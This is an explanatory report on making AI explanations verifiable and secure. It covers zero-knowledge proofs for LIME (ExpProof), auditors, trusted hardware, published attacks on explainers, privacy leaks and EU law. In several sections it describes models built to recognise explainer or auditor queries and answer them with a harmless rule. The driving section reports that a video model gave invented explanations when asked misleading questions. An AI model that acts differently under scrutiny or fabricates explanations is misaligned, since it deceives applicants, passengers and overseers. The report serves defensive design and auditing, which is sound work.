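To commit to its model, the bank feeds the model's weights into a public function and publishes the result, a short string of characters called a commitment. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and the bank cannot find other weights that give the same string. A simple commitment is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the data together with a long random number. Without the random number, anyone could discover a committed income by hashing every plausible income and looking for a match.

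A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A citizen can prove that she qualifies without disclosing her income. In general, the prover shows that they know a secret w for which

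C(x, w) = y

where C is a computation that both sides know, x the public input and y the public result. Here x is the threshold, w the income and y the answer "true". This alone would prove little, since anybody can think of a number below 30,000. The statement must also connect w to something the citizen cannot choose freely, such as a commitment signed by the tax office. In ExpProof, w contains the model's weights, and the proof also shows that they match the bank's published commitment.

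To build such a proof, software first breaks the computation into additions and multiplications of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. It encodes the intermediate results in polynomials and commits to them. If any step is wrong, two polynomials that should be equal will differ, and the verifier can detect this by comparing them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 100 or less agree at no more than 100 points, so with a million possible points, a false calculation has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing one check. Real systems have far more points. The prover mixes random values into the polynomials so that the checked points reveal nothing about the weights.

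In many systems, the prover derives the random points from a hash of the commitments, which it cannot predict before committing. The verifier then does not have to send the points, and the whole proof fits into one file.

### From the bank's commitment to the applicant's check

For a loan application, the procedure has six steps:

1. Before it takes any applications, the bank publishes commitments to the model's weights and to a random number r₁. The model's architecture and the LIME settings are public.
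2. The applicant sends her application and a random number r₂ of her own.
3. The bank adds r₁ and r₂ and feeds the sum into Poseidon, a hash function that is cheap to use inside such proofs. The output determines the altered copies of the application that LIME needs.
4. The model decides on the application and on each copy. The bank fits LIME's linear model to these answers and selects the features with the largest coefficients.
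5. The bank sends the decision, the explanation and the proof.
6. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments, her application and r₂.

Neither side can choose the copies. Suppose each side picks a random number from 0 to 9, and the result is the last digit of the sum. If the bank has committed to 7 and the applicant sends 5, the result is 2. The bank cannot change its 7 after seeing her 5, and she cannot aim for a particular result because she does not know the 7.

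The applicant still has to take two precautions. She should get the commitment from a public register, not from the bank's letter, because the bank could otherwise commit to a different model for each applicant. If the bank reports a technical error and asks her to apply again, she should send the same random number, because the bank could otherwise repeat the draw until it got an explanation it liked.

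### Checking a solution instead of recomputing it

Every calculation inside a zero-knowledge proof costs far more than usual, and LIME needs many. The most awkward step is fitting the linear model. If all copies count equally, LIME looks for the coefficients w that minimise

l(w) = (1/2n) × Σ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ)² + α × Σ |wⱼ|

where zᵢ is one of the n copies and yᵢ the model's answer to it. The second sum pushes small coefficients to zero, which keeps the explanation short. Software usually solves this problem by improving an initial guess over many rounds.

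Yadav and colleagues let the bank do this outside the proof. The proof only has to show that the solution is good enough, and for that it needs a lower limit on l. Optimisation theory supplies a second function g, with its own variables v, whose value never exceeds the smallest possible value of l:

g(v) ≤ l(best w) ≤ l(bank's w)

The difference l(w) − g(v) is the duality gap. If it is at most ε, the bank's solution is within ε of the best one. The bank submits w together with a suitable v, and the proof calculates l and g once each instead of repeating the search.

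With one copy and one feature, for example, let l(w) = ½(1 − w)² + 0.1|w|. The matching lower limit is g(v) = −½v² − v, for v between −0.1 and 0.1. Both l(0.9) and g(−0.1) equal 0.095, so the gap is zero and 0.9 must be the best coefficient. If the bank claims 0.5, l is 0.175 and the gap is 0.08. No other v gives a smaller gap, because g never exceeds 0.095 in that range.

The experiments allowed a gap of 0.001, so any coefficient from about 0.86 to 0.94 would pass in this example. The tolerance was wider in the experiments themselves, because the copies differed little from the application (with a standard deviation of 0.2), so changing a coefficient hardly affected the fit. By the same calculation, the bank could move the coefficient of a feature that varies independently of the others by up to about 0.22 in either direction. That could reverse the order of two features with similar coefficients.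 Yadav and colleagues therefore want the threshold to be public and set by the customer or a regulator.

Additions and multiplications cannot directly express functions such as the exponential. For these functions, the proof contains a table of precomputed values and shows that each result appears in it.

### Data, models and costs

The experiments used three public data sets with 14 to 23 features: Adult Income, German Credit and a set of credit card records. The models were small, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the random forests. Rounding the networks' weights to four decimal places, which the proof software requires, lowered accuracy by about 1%. LIME used 300 copies and reported five features.

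Yadav and colleagues compared four variants of standard LIME. They drew the copies from either a normal or a uniform distribution, and either gave closer copies more weight or weighted all copies equally. To measure faithfulness, they counted how often the linear model and the real model agreed on 1,000 points near the application. The variants differed little in faithfulness, although the normal distribution did slightly better on the credit card data, which had the most features. Both the normal distribution and the weighting made the proofs require more computation. They recommend the normal distribution without weighting.

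A fifth method, BorderLIME, deals with applications that are far from the decision boundary. In the earlier example, the bank refuses everyone over 60 who owes more than 10,000 euros. Suppose LIME's copies typically differ from the application by three years and 2,000 euros. For an applicant aged 62 who owes 12,000, some copies get approval, so LIME can identify both age and debt. For an applicant aged 75 who owes 40,000, all 300 copies would almost certainly be refusals. LIME would then give every feature a coefficient of zero, and the bank could prove that it had calculated this uninformative result correctly. BorderLIME moves away from the application in several random directions until the decision changes, and runs LIME at the nearest such point. Its explanations were at least as faithful as those of standard LIME, but they describe a different point from the applicant's own.

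| Model and method | Time to prove | Time to verify | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, standard LIME (maximum) | 1.5 minutes | 0.12 seconds | 13 KB |
| Random forest, standard LIME (average) | 2.0 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16 KB |
| Random forest, BorderLIME (average) | 8.5 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17 KB |

Yadav and colleagues' maximum of 1.5 minutes therefore applies only to neural networks with standard LIME. Even so, a bank could afford these proofs. At that maximum, proofs for 1,000 applications would take 25 hours on their server, which had 64 processors and no graphics card. The bank could also save money by preparing proofs only for refusals.

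The proof takes vastly more computation than the calculation it verifies. One run of the network on the Adult Income data takes about 500 multiplications, so the application and its 300 copies take about 150,000, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The explanations became more faithful on all three data sets when the researchers used 5,000 copies, but the figures in the table are for 300. More copies would probably make the proof slower, because it has to verify the model's answer to each one.

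### Larger models and SHAP

Most later work aims to prove the model's answer, not its explanation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies a proof system to DeepSeek-V3, a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and concludes that verifiable AI is "already within reach". But it describes the proofs as computationally intensive and expresses only a hope that graphics processors will make them several orders of magnitude faster. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no product for such proofs at any of the four vendors it examined, and it judges the overhead for the largest models to be orders of magnitude too high for commercial use. A LIME explanation with 300 copies would need about 300 times as many model runs as the answer alone.

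*zkComposer* (2026) tries to reduce the computation needed by splitting up the proof instead of producing a single large one for the whole model, as earlier systems did. This approach might suit ExpProof, because the model's answers to the 300 copies do not depend on one another.

Two papers from 2026 combine proofs with Shapley values, but neither gives a refused applicant a proof that an explanation was computed as promised, as ExpProof does. *Verified SHAP* calculates exact SHAP values for neural networks, or upper and lower limits if the exact calculation takes too long, but it does not hide the network from the person who checks the result. An auditor with access to the model could use it to test whether the usual sampling gives accurate SHAP values. *ZK-Value* uses zero-knowledge proofs, but its Shapley values measure how much each training record is worth. Like ExpProof, it reformulates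 the problem so that the proof takes less computation. It sorts similar records into groups and commits to the number in each group, which avoids comparing every pair of records.

A version of ExpProof for SHAP looks possible, since one common form of SHAP also fits a weighted linear model. The bank would also have to commit to its reference data, and an auditor would still have to check how the bank selected those records.

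### What a valid proof guarantees

A valid proof shows that the committed model made the decision and that LIME, with the published settings, produced the explanation from that model. This prevents several deceptions described in earlier sections, because the bank cannot explain a fairer model than the one it uses, pick a different rule list for each complaint, or rerun LIME until random sampling produces a favorable explanation. The bank can still choose settings that favor it before publishing them, so it would be better for a regulator to set them.

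The guarantee covers only the calculation. If the bank adds a credit rating to the application, the applicant has to check that rating separately. She should also read the coefficients from the verified result, because the bank can still word its letter misleadingly.

A biased classifier that recognises LIME's artificial queries and answers them by a harmless rule would also pass ExpProof's check. The bank would commit to the whole classifier, including the part that recognises the queries, and LIME would run correctly on it. Drawing the copies at random does not prevent this, because the classifier can recognise them without predicting them. ExpProof's sampling, as described, still adds noise to every feature, so a yes/no value can become a fraction, which the classifier could use to recognise the query.

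The public architecture makes this deception somewhat harder. If the bank has declared a network with two layers of 16 units, it cannot attach a separate random forest to detect queries, as Slack and colleagues did. It would have to train the declared network to behave the same way. Nobody appears to have tried this with ExpProof, but it seems feasible even in a small network, because a few units are enough to detect when a yes/no mark is neither 0 nor 1.

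The proof therefore establishes explanation integrity, not faithfulness. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a fully trustworthy explanation must be faithful and stable, resist attacks, and be verifiable while the model stays secret, and that their work addresses only the last of these conditions. If a bank is dishonest, the proof could even do harm, because applicants may assume that a proven explanation is true.

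A regulator could make the queries harder to recognise by prescribing a data generator like those of Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja, but the proof would then have to cover the generator too, which would take more computation. Yadav and colleagues suggest that future researchers design explainers that resist manipulation and take little computation to prove.

They also point out that a bank can train its model to give misleading explanations by adding a term to the training objective, and that preventing this requires a proof of training. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents such proofs for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Such a proof shows that the model came from the stated training method and committed data, so it would expose the extra term. But the bank could keep the stated method and add artificial cases with harmless answers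 to the data, much as Hegde and colleagues did to mislead LIME, so someone would still have to check that the committed records are real.

### An auditor who reruns the explainer

A regulator could send an auditor instead of asking for proofs. The auditor would sign a confidentiality agreement, receive the model and run LIME again. The computation costs almost nothing for a model of this size, so the main expenses are staff and contracts. However, the bank has to trust the auditor with its trade secrets, and the applicant has to trust a report she cannot check.

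The auditor has access to the model, so they can do more than repeat the bank's calculation. They can submit realistic cases, run other explainers, compare approval rates and look for a part of the model that treats artificial queries differently. These checks may miss a well-hidden switch, but ExpProof does not test for one at all.

In practice, auditors often don't get access to the model itself. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that audits rely on the developer's documentation, that the developer may choose which documents to share, and that independent tests may be impossible when the model or data cannot leave the company. An auditor also usually checks only some decisions, and the bank could change the model the day after the audit.

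### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, where software runs in encrypted memory that even the machine's operator cannot read. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how a remote user can check which software is running there. The processor computes a hash of the loaded software and signs it with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. A bank could run its model and LIME in such an enclave. The applicant's software would check the signature and compare the signed hash with a published reference value.

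Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype of this kind for safety tests of language models. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters in an enclave at Amazon's cloud service. Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on ordinary processors without one and $0.12 on a graphics card. The enclave was therefore 2.2 times as expensive as the same kind of processor without it, and about 48 times as expensive as the graphics card. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave.)

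Schnabl and colleagues expected that graphics cards with built-in protection could bring the overhead down to about five times. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that encrypting the connection between processor and graphics card adds less than 7% overhead for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter model. Trusted hardware is therefore already practical for models far too large for ExpProof. For a small loan model, even 100% overhead would be negligible.

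In return, the applicant and the bank have to trust the hardware manufacturer, which in the prototype was Amazon. They also have to trust that nobody has broken the protection, although researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses, including ways to infer secrets from an enclave's behaviour. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same computation on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. This makes the results more credible but also makes the model more likely to leak, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose it.

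ExpProof requires trust in its software and setup, though not in a chip manufacturer. It relies on about 3,700 lines of new code and an existing proof library, and a mistake in either could let false proofs through. Its commitment scheme, KZG, also needs a secret number during setup, and anyone who kept that number could forge proofs. Usually many participants generate the number together, and it stays secret if at least one of them is honest. Scaramuzza and colleagues list a setup without such secrets among five properties that a proof system for machine learning should have.

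| | ExpProof | Auditor under confidentiality | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per explanation | Up to 1.5 minutes on a server for a small network | Little computing, but staff and contracts | About twice the normal computing cost in the prototype |
| Who can see the model | The bank | The bank and the auditor | The bank, unless somebody breaks the protection |
| Whom the applicant must trust | The authors of the software and at least one participant in the setup | The auditor | The manufacturer and the authors of the software |
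| Decisions covered | All | Those the auditor checks | All |
| Can expose a model that recognises queries | No | Possibly | No |

The methods work better together. An auditor could examine the bank's model once and sign the commitment to it, and ExpProof would then link every later decision to the audited model. Schnabl and colleagues do something similar with hardware. The enclave publishes the audit result and a hash of the model in a public log, and then loads only a model with that hash. Each user receives signed evidence that connects the model, the audit result, their question and the answer. A bank that changed its model would need a new audit and a new commitment. The applicant would still have to trust the auditor's judgement of the model, but would no longer have to trust the bank's claim that it is using the same one.

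## Designing explanation and security together: intrusion detection, power grids and cars

A zero-knowledge proof protects one calculation in the explanation pipeline but not the steps around it, and it doesn't stop anyone from misusing what the explanation reveals. Some researchers therefore want developers to plan explanations and their security together from the start. Experiments on security software, power grids and cars support this, some more strongly than others.

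### Hiding a feature from a security analyst

An analyst who receives an alarm about a website may rely on the explanation when deciding whether to have the site taken down. In *Explainable but Vulnerable*, Mia and Pritom (2025) tried six published prediction-preserving attacks on explanations in cybersecurity. They used four public data sets, on phishing pages, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops, and four models, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. The explainers were LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients.

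Four of the attacks tried to hide one chosen feature, which in the phishing data was whether a site uses HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. All 134,850 harmless sites in the data use HTTPS, as do about half of the 100,945 phishing sites. A detector can therefore score well by labelling every site without HTTPS as phishing, although criminals can easily add it. A vendor who hid this feature from the explanations could conceal how easy the detector is to evade.

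| Attack | What the attacker controls | Result in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and Dasgupta's score swapping | The model's output | HTTPS fell from second place to last in a SHAP report, but two other versions of the attack left it visible |
| Slack and colleagues' switch between two rules | The model | A mark for new web domains always ranked third in LIME and then dropped out of the top five |
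| Hegde and colleagues' retraining against LIME | The model | A mark for failed logins fell from first place to third, and its weight from 0.35 to 0.14 |
| Laberge and colleagues' selected sample | The reference data | The SHAP value of the same mark changed sign |
| Small input changes found by a genetic algorithm | The input | The order of the features hardly changed |
| Small input changes towards a chosen explanation | The input | 4 of 50 attempts succeeded for online shops, and none for the other data sets |

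Mia and Pritom call all four hiding attacks highly effective, but their examples are more mixed. They say the selected sample produced a 200% reduction. Such a reduction takes a value from 0.1 to −0.1, which is just as far from zero, so the feature remains as prominent as before. They had also derived the mark for failed logins from a count of failed logins, and that count was the top feature in the same report. The retraining attack lowered the detector's F1 score from 82 to 77, which an operator who tracks performance might notice.

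The classifiers that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, which suggested running both explainers and comparing the results. Mia and Pritom combined detectors for LIME's and SHAP's queries in one classifier that switches between two rules, and it misled both explainers. Comparing LIME with SHAP is therefore a weak check against an attacker who expects it. Mia and Pritom also recommend using several explainers to defend against score swapping, although when they tried this, LIME and a second version of SHAP gave results similar to those of the first version.

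The attacks on the input may have failed for reasons that do not apply elsewhere. No code was available for the attack that succeeded four times, so Mia and Pritom rebuilt it from the published description. The original experiment reported a success rate of at least 97.5% on malware data. The attacks could also change only numerical columns. The online-shop data had three of these, while a photo has many thousands of colour values. Some of the changes were impossible in practice, such as a domain name with a fractional number of letters. Still, the results suggest that an organisation with this kind of data should first restrict who can change its model and reference data.

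No analysts took part, so we can't tell from the experiments whether a changed explanation would have changed their decisions. Leaving out users is common in this field. *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023), a review of 75 studies, found that researchers who design explanations for security staff test them on users in only 14% of cases.

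### Genuine explanations that help attackers of power grids

Attackers can also benefit from explanations that nobody has altered. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a doctoral thesis from Karlsruhe (Sánchez Collado, 2026), studies attackers who read explanations to find out which inputs a model relies on. The targets included intrusion detectors for electrical substations, software that recognises disturbances in the power supply, and industrial camera systems. Attacks guided by explanations had stronger effects with fewer changes than attacks without them. Explanations also helped attackers poison training data and copy models.

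The thesis tests a defence on Modbus TCP, a simple protocol that many substations still use to communicate with their equipment. Each message contains the address of a device. A detector may learn that attacks in its training data usually involved certain addresses, and then make little use of the rest of the message. An attacker who sees this weakness in an explanation can exploit it.

Sánchez Collado placed a program between the two sides to randomly change the device address for each session. The address then no longer predicts an attack, so the detector has to use other information. A random forest stayed about 95% accurate, and the explanations confirmed that it now relied much less on the address and more on the length and content of the messages.

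This was a small proof of concept with one protocol, and the shift in importance does not show how well the detector would work against an attacker who adapts to the new features. That attacker could use an explanation of the improved detector to see which features to imitate next. The defence also makes it harder to monitor explanations for tampering. A check that compares current explanations with stored ones will raise a false alarm when the security team starts changing the addresses, so that team needs to coordinate with whoever monitors the explanations.

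Sánchez Collado also recommends using a simple rule instead of machine learning where the rule is enough. For example, a program can detect one common way of intercepting traffic by checking whether the table that links network addresses to devices is consistent. Such a check doesn't need an explainer that attackers could target.

### False answers about a car's actions

A misleading question can be enough to make a language model give a false explanation. In *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) tested how well Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos, would explain a car's actions to passengers. They showed it six recorded driving scenes, each 4 to 12 seconds long.

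The model correctly answered ordinary questions about three of the scenes. In another, the car turned right and the researchers asked why it was turning left. The model replied that the car was turning left to avoid oncoming traffic. A second misleading question led it to report a red traffic light in a scene without traffic lights. In the last scene, the car drove through a red light, and the model explained that the light had turned green.

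The experiment is too small to estimate how often such errors occur. The ordinary questions were about recordings of real traffic and the deliberately difficult ones about simulated scenes, so the type of video may also have contributed to the errors. Nobody hacked any component. Video-LLaVA was separate from the system that drove the car, so it could only infer the reasons for the car's actions from the footage. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an assistant with access to the car's actual decisions would perform.

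Protecting the software from tampering is not enough, because, as Atakishiyev and colleagues point out, a passenger with impaired vision might ask a misleading question by mistake. They recommend training assistants to correct such questions, and would rather an assistant give no explanation than a convincing but invented one.

They also suggest that after an accident without witnesses, investigators could use a log of the car's actions and explanations. But if the assistant had wrongly said that the light was green, even a perfectly protected log would preserve that false statement. The log would also need to contain the camera images and the driving system's own data so that investigators could check the explanation.

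### The argument for joint design

Pachl and colleagues argue explicitly for designing explanation and security together. They write that adding explanations to a system "can introduce new risks and potential attack vectors, significantly affecting risk analysis". Sánchez Collado similarly calls explainability "not purely a defensive capability but a security-relevant interface".

One argument for designing explanation and security together is that people act on explanations. If an organisation protects only its predictions, an attacker can still influence what those people do by tampering with the explanations.

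An explainer also adds software, data and access rights to a system. SHAP needs reference data, which may be real customers' records that the scoring model no longer needs. LIME queries the model hundreds of times for each explanation, so a bank that limits queries to protect its model has to exempt the explainer, and anyone who takes over the explainer gets the same exemption.

Pachl and colleagues recommend considering these risks at every stage of development. The organisation should first decide who needs an explanation, for what purpose and in how much detail. It should then analyse the risks of the planned explainer, choose a method that discloses no more than necessary, and test the finished system against the published attacks that apply to it. This order matters because some decisions are hard to reverse. For example, a bank that has promised every customer a detailed explanation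 cannot easily withdraw it if it turns out to reveal too much.

### How explanations leak models and personal data

*Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies in which attackers used explanations to copy a model, find out whether someone's record was in the training data, or reconstruct private information.

The toy model from the beginning shows why copying becomes easier. For income and debt in thousands of euros, gradient saliency returns 0.5 and −1, which are the model's weights. An applicant who knows her own income, debt and score of 23 can then calculate the constant as 23 − 15 + 12 = 20, so she can copy the whole model with one application. Using only scores, she would need three applications, or 101 for a linear model with 100 features.

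For larger models, the copy is usually approximate. In one experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe, attackers needed 10 queries to copy a small image classifier to an accuracy of 95% when the queries returned gradients, and 1,000 when they returned only the predicted class.

A SHAP report can reveal the applicant's own data. In the toy example, it attributes −5 points to income and −4 to debt. Someone who obtains the report and knows the model's weights and the reference averages can solve

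−5 = 0.5 × (income − 40)

−4 = −1 × (debt − 8)

and learn that she earns 30,000 euros and owes 12,000, even though the report contains neither number. This exact calculation works for linear models with exact Shapley values. For other models, attackers have to estimate the relationship, for example by submitting their own data first and studying the explanations they receive. Researchers have done this with explanation services from Google, Microsoft and IBM.

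Attackers can less reliably find out whether a person's record was in the training data. One attack uses the distance between an applicant and her counterfactual. When set to wrongly identify 1% of outsiders as members of the training data, it recognised about 5% of the actual members in its best-known example and did hardly better than guessing on some other data.

Oksuz and colleagues warn against ranking explainers by such figures, because the attackers differed in knowledge and aims. Some studies also improved the attack method when they added explanations, so the explanations account for only part of the gain.

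Withdrawing explanations would not prevent all of these attacks. An attacker can query the model and calculate explanations without the provider's help, or steal a report that a customer received earlier. Oksuz and colleagues recommend protecting reports from theft with access control, encryption, limits on how long they are stored, and records of who has read them, but these measures do not help if the customer posts the report online.

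### When one protection weakens another

According to Nadeem and colleagues, legitimate users and attackers read explanations "in similar ways, but with opposing intent". Several protections therefore affect both groups.

A bank could offer a refused applicant several routes to approval, such as repaying debt, earning more or borrowing less. This gives her a choice, but Oksuz and colleagues report that diverse counterfactuals like these also make the model easier to copy, since each one reveals another part of the boundary between approval and refusal.

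Query limits slow down anyone trying to steal a model, but they also slow down applicants who look for contradictions in a company's explanations. A dishonest bank can therefore use a limit to avoid scrutiny and claim that it is a security measure.

Pachl and colleagues propose varying the level of detail in explanations according to the recipient's role. An auditor would then see more than an applicant, but a dishonest bank could also recognise the auditor's queries and answer them using a harmless rule in place of its real one. The auditor should therefore have full access for some tests and submit others through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

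Noise creates another conflict, between privacy and auditing. In one study in the review, clipping, masking or adding noise to explanations reduced leaks about the training data by 46.5% to 95%, with little loss of usefulness. However, an auditor who recalculates a noisy explanation gets different numbers, and the bank can blame any discrepancy on the noise. To prevent this, the bank should record the random seed for each explanation, keep it from the public and disclose it to the auditor.

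Only an analysis that covers both security and explanation is likely to reveal such conflicts in advance, and the organisation still has to decide whose interests come first. If the bank decides alone, it will probably give more weight to its trade secrets than to an applicant's ability to prove discrimination, so a regulator should review the decision.

### Three replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that, for important decisions, organisations should use models that people can understand directly instead of explaining complex models afterwards. Nadeem and colleagues also recommend designing models to be interpretable. The toy loan model needs no separate explainer, because its formula shows how it reached every score. Having no separate explainer rules out manipulations that exploit a mismatch between model and explainer, including Slack and colleagues' switch and the choice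 of SHAP's reference data.

For a loan service with a few dozen features, a simple, readable model is probably the best starting point, provided it is accurate enough. But someone can still alter the input, replace the model or reword the letter. A company can also show people a readable model that is not the one it uses, as in fairwashing. Nadeem and colleagues note that even a decision tree becomes incomprehensible if numbers replace the names of its features. A readable model also can't be kept secret from anyone who receives its full formula. For photos or videos, such a model is rarely available.

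Another argument for keeping the model and explainer separate is that each is easier to test and replace. If a SHAP library has a flaw, a bank can install a new version without retraining its model. Pachl and colleagues agree that separation lets developers examine threats to the explainer independently, but point out that attackers can exploit the gap between the two components. The bank can design the components jointly and still keep them separate, by analysing the threats to both together and retesting the whole pipeline whenever it replaces either one.

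Protection also takes time and money. The checks need little computing for a loan model, but someone has to investigate every failure. If the bank sends 10,000 refusals a month and 0.5% of the untampered explanations fail, its staff must review 50 cases. That workload seems reasonable for loans but excessive for film recommendations. An organisation with a limited budget should start with controls that protect many explanations at once, such as requiring two people to approve every change to the model.

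### A design for a loan service

The table applies ordinary software controls to the bank's explanation pipeline. It is an illustration, not a tested product.

| Stage | Threat | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Someone changes a record after the applicant submits it | The applicant receives a signed copy | False information in the original application |
| Model | Someone replaces the approved model | The server loads only a model file with a valid signature | Bias or a backdoor that was there when the bank signed the file |
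| Reference data | Someone substitutes a convenient sample | The server compares the data with a hash that the auditor holds | A biased sample that the auditor accepted |
| Explainer and settings | An update or a changed setting alters the results | The bank signs the explainer's version and fixes its settings | Settings that favoured the bank from the start |
| Running service | A fault or an intruder changes the explanations | The bank regularly submits test inputs with known explanations | An attack that recognises the tests or waits for a trigger |
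| Letter or web page | Software alters the reason on its way to the applicant | A signature covers the application, decision and explanation together | A misleading reason that the server signed |
| Records | An employee edits or deletes an entry | The bank keeps a tamper-evident log | Events that nobody recorded |
| Later review | The bank reports results that its pipeline did not produce | An independent party recomputes a random sample | Rare changes, and a model built to fool the explainer |
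| Access to reports | An outsider collects explanations | The bank restricts access and deletes old reports | Reports that customers share, and explanations that attackers calculate themselves |
| Release | A check fails | The bank withholds the explanation and a person reviews the case | Failures that the bank or an attacker causes on purpose |

In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one. If an employee changes Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's entry. An administrator could recalculate all the later hashes to hide the change, so the bank should regularly send the latest hash to a regulator or another outside party. The log should record the versions of the model and explainer, the settings, the random seed and the results of all checks.

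The bank can save the approved pipeline's explanations for some invented applicants, then generate them again every day and compare the results. A difference shows that something has changed, but a match does not show that the saved explanations were right. To test whether the explainer is correct, the bank can run it on a simple formula with a known answer. For the toy model, SHAP should return −5 for income and −4 for debt. Explainers that use random samples need a fixed seed or a small tolerance for differences.

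Suppose an employee replaces the reference data with wealthier applicants whose average income is 50,000 euros instead of 40,000. The data's hash no longer matches the one the auditor recorded. Even if the bank forgets to check the hash, the change is detectable because the test applicant's attribution for income moves from −5 to −10. The service then stops sending explanations and alerts the staff. But if the bank had chosen the wealthier sample before the auditor recorded the hash, −10 would be the saved result and every check would succeed. The auditor therefore has to examine the choice of reference data before approving it.

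Recomputing a sample of explanations is more likely to detect tampering when more of them have been changed. If the bank alters 1% of its 10,000 monthly explanations, an auditor who recomputes 300 random ones has about a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance of missing them all is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. If the bank alters only one explanation, the chance of finding it is 3%, so the auditor should also recompute the explanation for any applicant who complains. The auditor needs a separate copy of the software and must get the applications and decisions from a source the bank cannot edit. Otherwise, both calculations may contain the same error.

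Withholding an explanation protects the applicant from a false reason but leaves her without any, and the bank may have a legal duty to give one. If the bank still sends the refusal, it could falsely claim a technical failure whenever giving a reason would be embarrassing, and an attacker could cause failures to disrupt the service. The bank should postpone the refusal until somebody has reviewed the case, set a deadline for the review, and report the number of failures to its regulator.

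### Applying the design to vehicles

For cars, developers can build such an analysis into an existing process. Under ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles, manufacturers identify what an attacker could damage, how an attack could happen and how serious the consequences would be, then decide how to treat each risk. They can include the explanation on a car's screen in this process, along with the brakes and cameras.

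Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a speed limit sign, and a Tesla Model S misread 35 mph as 85 mph and accelerated. If the screen had displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", a passenger might have noticed the mistake and stopped the car. An accurate explanation can therefore help people detect an attack on a prediction. But an intruder who could change the message to "Overtaking a slow vehicle" would remove that warning.

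The analysis should therefore cover the path from the driving system to the screen. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) examines cybersecurity and explainability within one framework for vehicle testing. It counts communication with passengers among the seven main functions of an autonomous vehicle, but describes entertainment software and vehicle warnings as irrelevant to safety. An explanation screen could fit either group. If passengers use it to decide whether to press an emergency stop button, the manufacturer should protect it as a safety function, even if it runs on the same computer as the music player.

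Some controls from the loan design need changes for cars, because a driver may have only a few seconds to take over the steering, while a bank can delay a letter for a day. The car can verify signatures when it starts and recompute explanations after the journey. If a check fails on the road, the car should remove the doubtful explanation but still display the request to take over.

Fixed tests are also easy to prepare for. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a car to react to standard test dummies but not to pedestrians in different clothes. Similarly, a developer could train an assistant to correct one well-known misleading question about a left turn. Testers should vary the questions and scenes, and keep some of them secret.

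A cybersecurity analysis focuses on attacks, so it may still miss an honest passenger's mistaken question. The manufacturer also has to test for false answers in the assistant's ordinary safety checks. The safety and security teams should share their results, because an attacker could use any question that reliably produces a false answer.

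## EU law on explanations and on cybersecurity

The EU's AI Act and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) both require certain decisions to be explained, and both impose security duties, but neither expressly requires anyone to protect an explanation from tampering. Whether the security duties cover explanations depends on how courts read them and on who did the tampering.

Most duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. According to the law firm COBALT, these uses include creditworthiness assessment. The Act distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. If a bank buys its loan model from an outside firm, the firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both.

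| Provision | Who owes what | To whom | Applies to loan models from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | The provider builds in automatic logging | No individual; authorities enforce it | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider supplies the information needed to interpret outputs | The deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | The provider makes the system accurate, robust and secure | No individual; authorities enforce it | 2 December 2027 |
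| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer explains certain decisions | The person affected | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably later in practice |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Whoever controls the data explains automated decisions | The person affected | May 2018 |

Article 13 requires the provider to give the bank complete and correct instructions, including, where applicable, information about features that help to explain the output. It does not require the provider to include LIME, SHAP or any other explainer. A refused applicant cannot rely on this article, because the information is meant for the bank.

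The logs under Article 12 are meant to help identify risks and monitor the system in operation. The article does not mention explanations, so a provider could probably comply with a log that leaves out the reference data and the explainer's settings. It also does not require the log to be tamper-evident.

Only Article 86 gives the applicant a right of her own. Under *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes critical infrastructure such as power grids, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Since the GDPR covers decisions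 based solely on automated processing, Article 86 matters most when an employee decides based on a model's score.

### Why the date of Article 86 is uncertain

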